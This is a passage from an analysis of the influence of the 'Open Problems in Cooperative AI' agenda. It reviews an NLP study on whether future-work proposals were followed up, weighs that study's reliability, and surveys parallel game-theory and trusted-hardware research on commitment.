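Researchers don't have to rely on citations alone to find later work on a problem. Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) also searched by content in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*. They collected 72,070 proposals for future work from 23,113 papers on language processing published between 1979 and 2025. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the proposals from the papers' closing sections and sorted them by type.

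The researchers then looked for later papers that had taken up each proposal:

1. They listed later papers that cited the source paper.
2. They searched the whole collection for later papers with similar content, using the proposal and the source paper's abstract as the query. Similarity of meaning made up 70% of a candidate's score and shared words 30%.
3. They kept candidates that scored above a threshold, up to five for each proposal.
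4. Gemini compared the proposal with each candidate's abstract and answered "yes", "partial" or "no".

A proposal counted as followed up if any candidate received a "yes" or a "partial". By this standard, 50.0% of the proposals were followed up. The search found no candidate for 16.3% of the proposals, and these counted as not followed up.

| Type of proposal | Number | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|
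| Fix a limitation of the study | 35,529 | 44.7% |
| Extend it to other data, languages or tasks | 21,800 | 53.8% |
| Take a new direction | 10,643 | 53.7% |
| Apply the results in practice | 4,096 | 65.8% |

Boriceanu and colleagues suggest that applications get the most follow-up because they name a concrete use, while limitations can point to hard technical problems that don't make attractive papers. Follow-up also varied by subject, from 37.3% for defences against adversarial attacks to 62.5% for a long-established topic in the analysis of sentence meaning. The subjects with the most follow-up tended to have active communities and clear ways to evaluate results.

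### How reliable the 50% is

Two people who had not helped write the paper checked 200 of the proposals for follow-up. One found it for 37% and the other for 52%. Their kappa of 0.38 implies that they agreed on about 69% of the proposals, compared with about 49% expected by chance.

The two readers disagreed most over 50 borderline cases, where the search had found a close match but Gemini had rejected it. The stricter reader also rejected all 50, while the more generous one accepted 23. Whether a paper on a nearby subject counts as follow-up evidently depends heavily on who is judging.

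The stricter reader accepted 73% of the cases that Gemini had counted as follow-up. Multiplying 50.0% by 0.73 gives the researchers' more cautious estimate of about 37%, which corrects only for false matches. The more generous reader accepted 79% of those cases and many that Gemini had rejected, so by that reader's standard the true rate could be above 50%.

The 50% figure also calls for caution because it includes "partial" cases, which Gemini's instructions define as work on the same topic that does not do what the proposal asked for. Boriceanu and colleagues counted these cases because they show some engagement with the proposed direction, but a reader could easily conclude that half of the proposals were carried out.

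Some detailed results also suggest coincidental matches. One researcher with only eight papers in the collection was credited with following up 1,042 proposals by other people. A journal that published about 2% of the papers supplied the earliest follow-up for about 15% of the successful proposals. Influential papers could explain part of this, but the search may also have matched a few broadly worded abstracts with many proposals.

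Of the follow-up that the researchers detected, 62.9% came within two years of the proposal and 78.8% within five. Only 2.9% came between the sixth and tenth years, but another 18.3% came later. If nobody takes up a proposal for more than ten years, a matching paper is more likely to be a coincidence than a response.

In 93.1% of cases, the source paper and its follow-up had no author in common. Boriceanu and colleagues take this to suggest that proposals for future work serve as public signals of research opportunities, though they acknowledge that many groups work on related problems in parallel. Coincidental matches also inflate the figure, because they nearly always involve different authors. The paper gives no separate figure for follow-up work that cited its source, so it doesn't show how much work a citation search misses.

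### What carries over to a broad agenda

The two-part search would suit the 2020 agenda well. An analyst could look for later work on each named problem, both among papers that cite the agenda and in the wider literature, and have two people judge the matches. Most follow-up work would also have appeared by now if it arrived as quickly as in the language-processing study.

The difference between applications and limitations suggests that concrete requests are easier to take up than general ones. If so, researchers would be more likely to take up the agenda's request for languages for commitment contracts than its request to explore decentralised institutions. However, a general request is easier to match with a later paper, so it might appear to receive more follow-up even if it gave researchers less to work with.

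The 50% figure does not apply to the agenda, because most of the proposals in the study were next steps for a particular method or data set, and the collection covered a single field with well-kept records. The agenda's problems extend into economics, law and political science, where an equivalent search would need other databases. An abstract may also be too short to show whether a paper has answered a broad question, such as whether the axioms of social choice suit groups that include machines.

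Even a high rate of follow-up would not show that the agenda caused it. One useful check would be to search papers published before a proposal. They cannot be responses to it, so matches would show how much similar research was already under way. This search would probably find somewhat fewer matches than a search of later papers even if the proposal had no influence, because authors usually avoid proposing what someone has already done. Boriceanu and colleagues searched only later papers. For the agenda's problems on commitment, however, even a small search of earlier papers finds a well-developed line of work.

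### Commitment in evolutionary game theory

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread in a population whose members copy those who earn more. The Anh Han of Teesside University and his colleagues used it to study commitments years before the agenda appeared. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) cites the group's 2012 and 2013 models of commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper was first posted in September 2020 and extended a 2019 conference paper.

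They asked whether a deal made in advance can help firms that should choose different technologies. With payoffs from their examples, a firm earns 5 if it alone adopts a high-benefit technology, while the other firm earns 1 from a low-benefit one. If both adopt the high-benefit technology, competition cuts their earnings to 2 each. Each firm does better with the high-benefit technology whatever the other does, so both adopt it and together earn 4, instead of the 6 they would earn by choosing different technologies.

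To avoid this, one firm can pay 1 to arrange a deal in which it adopts the high-benefit technology and pays the other firm 1.5 to adopt the low-benefit one. Both then earn 2.5 instead of the 2 they would earn by competing. Ogbo and colleagues found that firms that propose such deals can take over the population if deals are cheap to arrange and competition is severe. In larger groups, deals helped most when the market needed a mixture of the two technologies.

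In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2021) studies how an institution should get people to join an agreement and keep it. Before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player decides whether to commit to cooperating. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and they then split its cost. The institution can spend a fixed budget per person on rewarding players who keep the commitment or on punishing those who break it.

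Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, the commitment costs 3 in total and the budget is 2 per person. With rewards, two players who commit and cooperate each get 1 - 1.5 + 2 = 1.5. With punishments, they each get 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, because there is no one to punish. They would have done better by refusing to commit and defecting. Players who refuse to commit also escape punishment, since they never made a promise.

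At the same budget, rewards therefore produced more cooperation than punishments in most cases. The exceptions had both a low budget and a low cost of commitment. Setting aside part of the budget to pay people for joining often raised cooperation further, especially when the institution used the rest for punishment. Han assumed that a reward costs the institution the same as a punishment of equal effect, and noted that rewards could become expensive once nearly everyone complied.

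The strategy that did best in these simulations was to accept the commitment, cooperate if the other player also accepted, and otherwise defect. This is close to the conditional promise that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* uses to resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model also addresses a problem raised in the agenda, predicting how others respond to commitments. Someone searching by content could easily classify the paper as a follow-up, but it does not cite the agenda, and the model grew out of the group's earlier work.

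The funding supports this explanation. A Leverhulme research fellowship called "Incentives for Commitment Compliance" paid for the 2021 study. The fellowship's reference number begins with "RF-2020", which suggests that Han had planned the project before the agenda came out in mid-December 2020. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, supported the 2020 paper on firms, so at least one funder interested in AI safety was already paying for research on commitment.

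*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025), a later paper from the group, used the same payoffs as the 2021 study but let either player end the game, in which case both received a fixed amount between 0 and 1. Players became somewhat more willing to commit, but most then left instead of cooperating.

Song and Han compared two ways to correct this. A strict rule rewarded only committed players who cooperated, while a flexible rule rewarded any committed player who did not defect, including those who left. The strict rule produced more cooperation because players could not leave and still collect the reward. But the flexible rule could produce higher total welfare when the payoff for leaving was high and the budget for rewards was small.

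The 2025 paper does not cite the agenda either, but it may be indirectly connected to it. Its opening sentence calls commitment a cornerstone of solving problems in human societies and multi-agent systems, and one of the seven references for that sentence, the 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, cites the agenda. This is very weak evidence of influence, because any of the other six references could support the sentence and the model comes from Han's earlier work.

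### Committing to forget

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) starts from a different tradition and studies what agents could achieve if they could promise to forget something and prove that they had. People cannot do this, but a program might if it ran inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that hides data from the machine's owner and lets outsiders verify which program is running.

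Schlegel and Sun's main example is a problem described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once the buyer has seen it, they no longer need to pay. If the buyer can commit to forget the information unless the sale goes through, the seller can safely reveal it. Schlegel and Sun suggest that two countries on the brink of war could use the same method. Their generals could inspect each other's weapons, negotiate as if they knew who would win, and then forget what they had seen.

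The paper models this ability as a hypothetical pill that a player can take once, in view of the other players. Real hardware would be less dependable. Schlegel and Sun point out that attackers have extracted secrets from trusted environments by observing side effects such as the timing of memory access.

The subject of *Conditional Recall* fits two passages in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, one listing trusted hardware as a commitment device and another on technology that lets others use private data for a single purpose, but its reference list does not include the agenda. *Conditional Recall* traces the general idea of commitment to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 article on programs that read each other's code before they interact. It credits a 2019 paper by Vincent Conitzer for the question of whether agents could commit to forgetting.

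Dafoe and colleagues also cite a 2004 work by Tennenholtz, apparently the same one, when they discuss commitment devices. The two documents may therefore be similar because they draw on the same sources. Conitzer later received money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, but his 2019 paper predates both the foundation and the published agenda.

| Work | Question about commitment | Earlier work it draws on | Lists the agenda |
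|---|---|---|---|
| Ogbo and colleagues, 2020 | Can deals lead firms to choose different technologies? | The group's models from 2012 onwards | No, it came first |
| Han, 2021 | Should an institution reward, punish or pay people to join? | The group's models from 2013 onwards | No |
| Song and Han, 2025 | What changes if players can leave? | Han's 2021 model | No, but it lists the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues |
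| Schlegel and Sun, 2025 | What can agents gain by committing to forget? | Schelling, Tennenholtz and Conitzer | No |

### What the parallel work implies

These four papers show that research on commitment had its own questions, methods and funding before the agenda appeared, and that some of it continued in the same direction afterwards. Crediting the agenda with every later paper on its commitment problems would therefore overstate its influence. This also applies to papers that cite it, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues.

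The four papers are not a proper comparison group, so they cannot show how much research on commitment would exist without the agenda. They are few and hand-picked, three come from one research group, and a missing citation does not prove that the researchers never read the agenda. Uncredited influence is unlikely for Han's group, since each of its papers has a clear source in the group's previous work. It is less clear whether *Conditional Recall* was influenced, because the agenda's ideas may have reached it through later research on cooperation between AI systems.

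The parallel work is also relevant to the agenda's aim of getting separate research communities to talk to each other. Han's group had spent years studying when people join and keep agreements, and builders of commitment devices for AI agents could use its findings. A paper that combines the two lines of work would be a better sign of the agenda's success than another citation. It could, for example, test whether learning agents also respond better to rewards for keeping a commitment than to punishments for breaking it.

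### The agenda's own citation analysis

The agenda's influence could also appear as a change in the field's overall balance, even if few papers credited it. Dafoe and colleagues claimed that machine learning had concentrated on pure conflict, and the citation data they used to support this could serve as a baseline. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent subjects into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then measured how often papers from different fields cited each group.

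| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations that went to work on pure conflict |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | About 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

The share in machine learning was thus at least five times as high as in economics. The figures show that machine learning focused more on pure conflict than other fields did, although such work was still a minority of its multi-agent research.

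Dafoe and colleagues called the keywords a rough proxy, since a citation of research on conflict can also serve cooperation. They mention that work on poker produced an algorithm that other researchers later used to improve results in mixed-motive games. A paper on cooperation that cited the poker research for that algorithm would increase the share for pure conflict.

An analyst could test for a shift by applying the same keywords to papers from each year before and after 2020. In an invented example, machine-learning papers from 2019 contain 10,000 multi-agent citations, and 1,200 of them (12%) are to work on pure conflict. Papers from 2025 contain 40,000, and 3,200 of them (8%) are to such work. The share has fallen by a third, even though the number has more than doubled. If the share in economics stayed at 2%, the change would be specific to machine learning.

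The keywords would need checking first, because "chess" may now appear in a paper that tests a language model's reasoning, and a paper about teams of language-model agents may study cooperation without using any of the older terms. The analyst should also report all three categories: pure conflict, shared goals and mixed motives. More research on agents with a shared goal would lower the share for pure conflict even if there were no increase in research on mixed motives, where problems of trust and commitment arise.

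Even a clear shift would not show that the agenda caused it. Dafoe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that multi-agent reinforcement learning already seemed to be "naturally reorienting" towards games of common interest. Programs had also beaten the best human players at chess, go and poker, which left less to achieve in those games, and researchers could later study new kinds of agents built on language models. If the share had been falling by one percentage point a year before 2020 and kept falling at that rate, the agenda would not be needed to explain the decline.

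A sudden acceleration after 2020 would be better evidence, but the *Nature* comment and the Cooperative AI Foundation came so soon after the agenda that the analyst could not separate their effects from the agenda's using yearly figures. The analyst could also check whether researchers who attended the 2020 workshop changed subject more than similar researchers who did not. That comparison would be biased too, because people already turning to cooperation had more reason to attend.

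None of the eleven citing works described earlier repeats the analysis, though other work may have. Anyone who tries to repeat it will have to reconstruct part of the method, because the agenda gives only three sample keywords and omits the database, the years covered and the number of papers.
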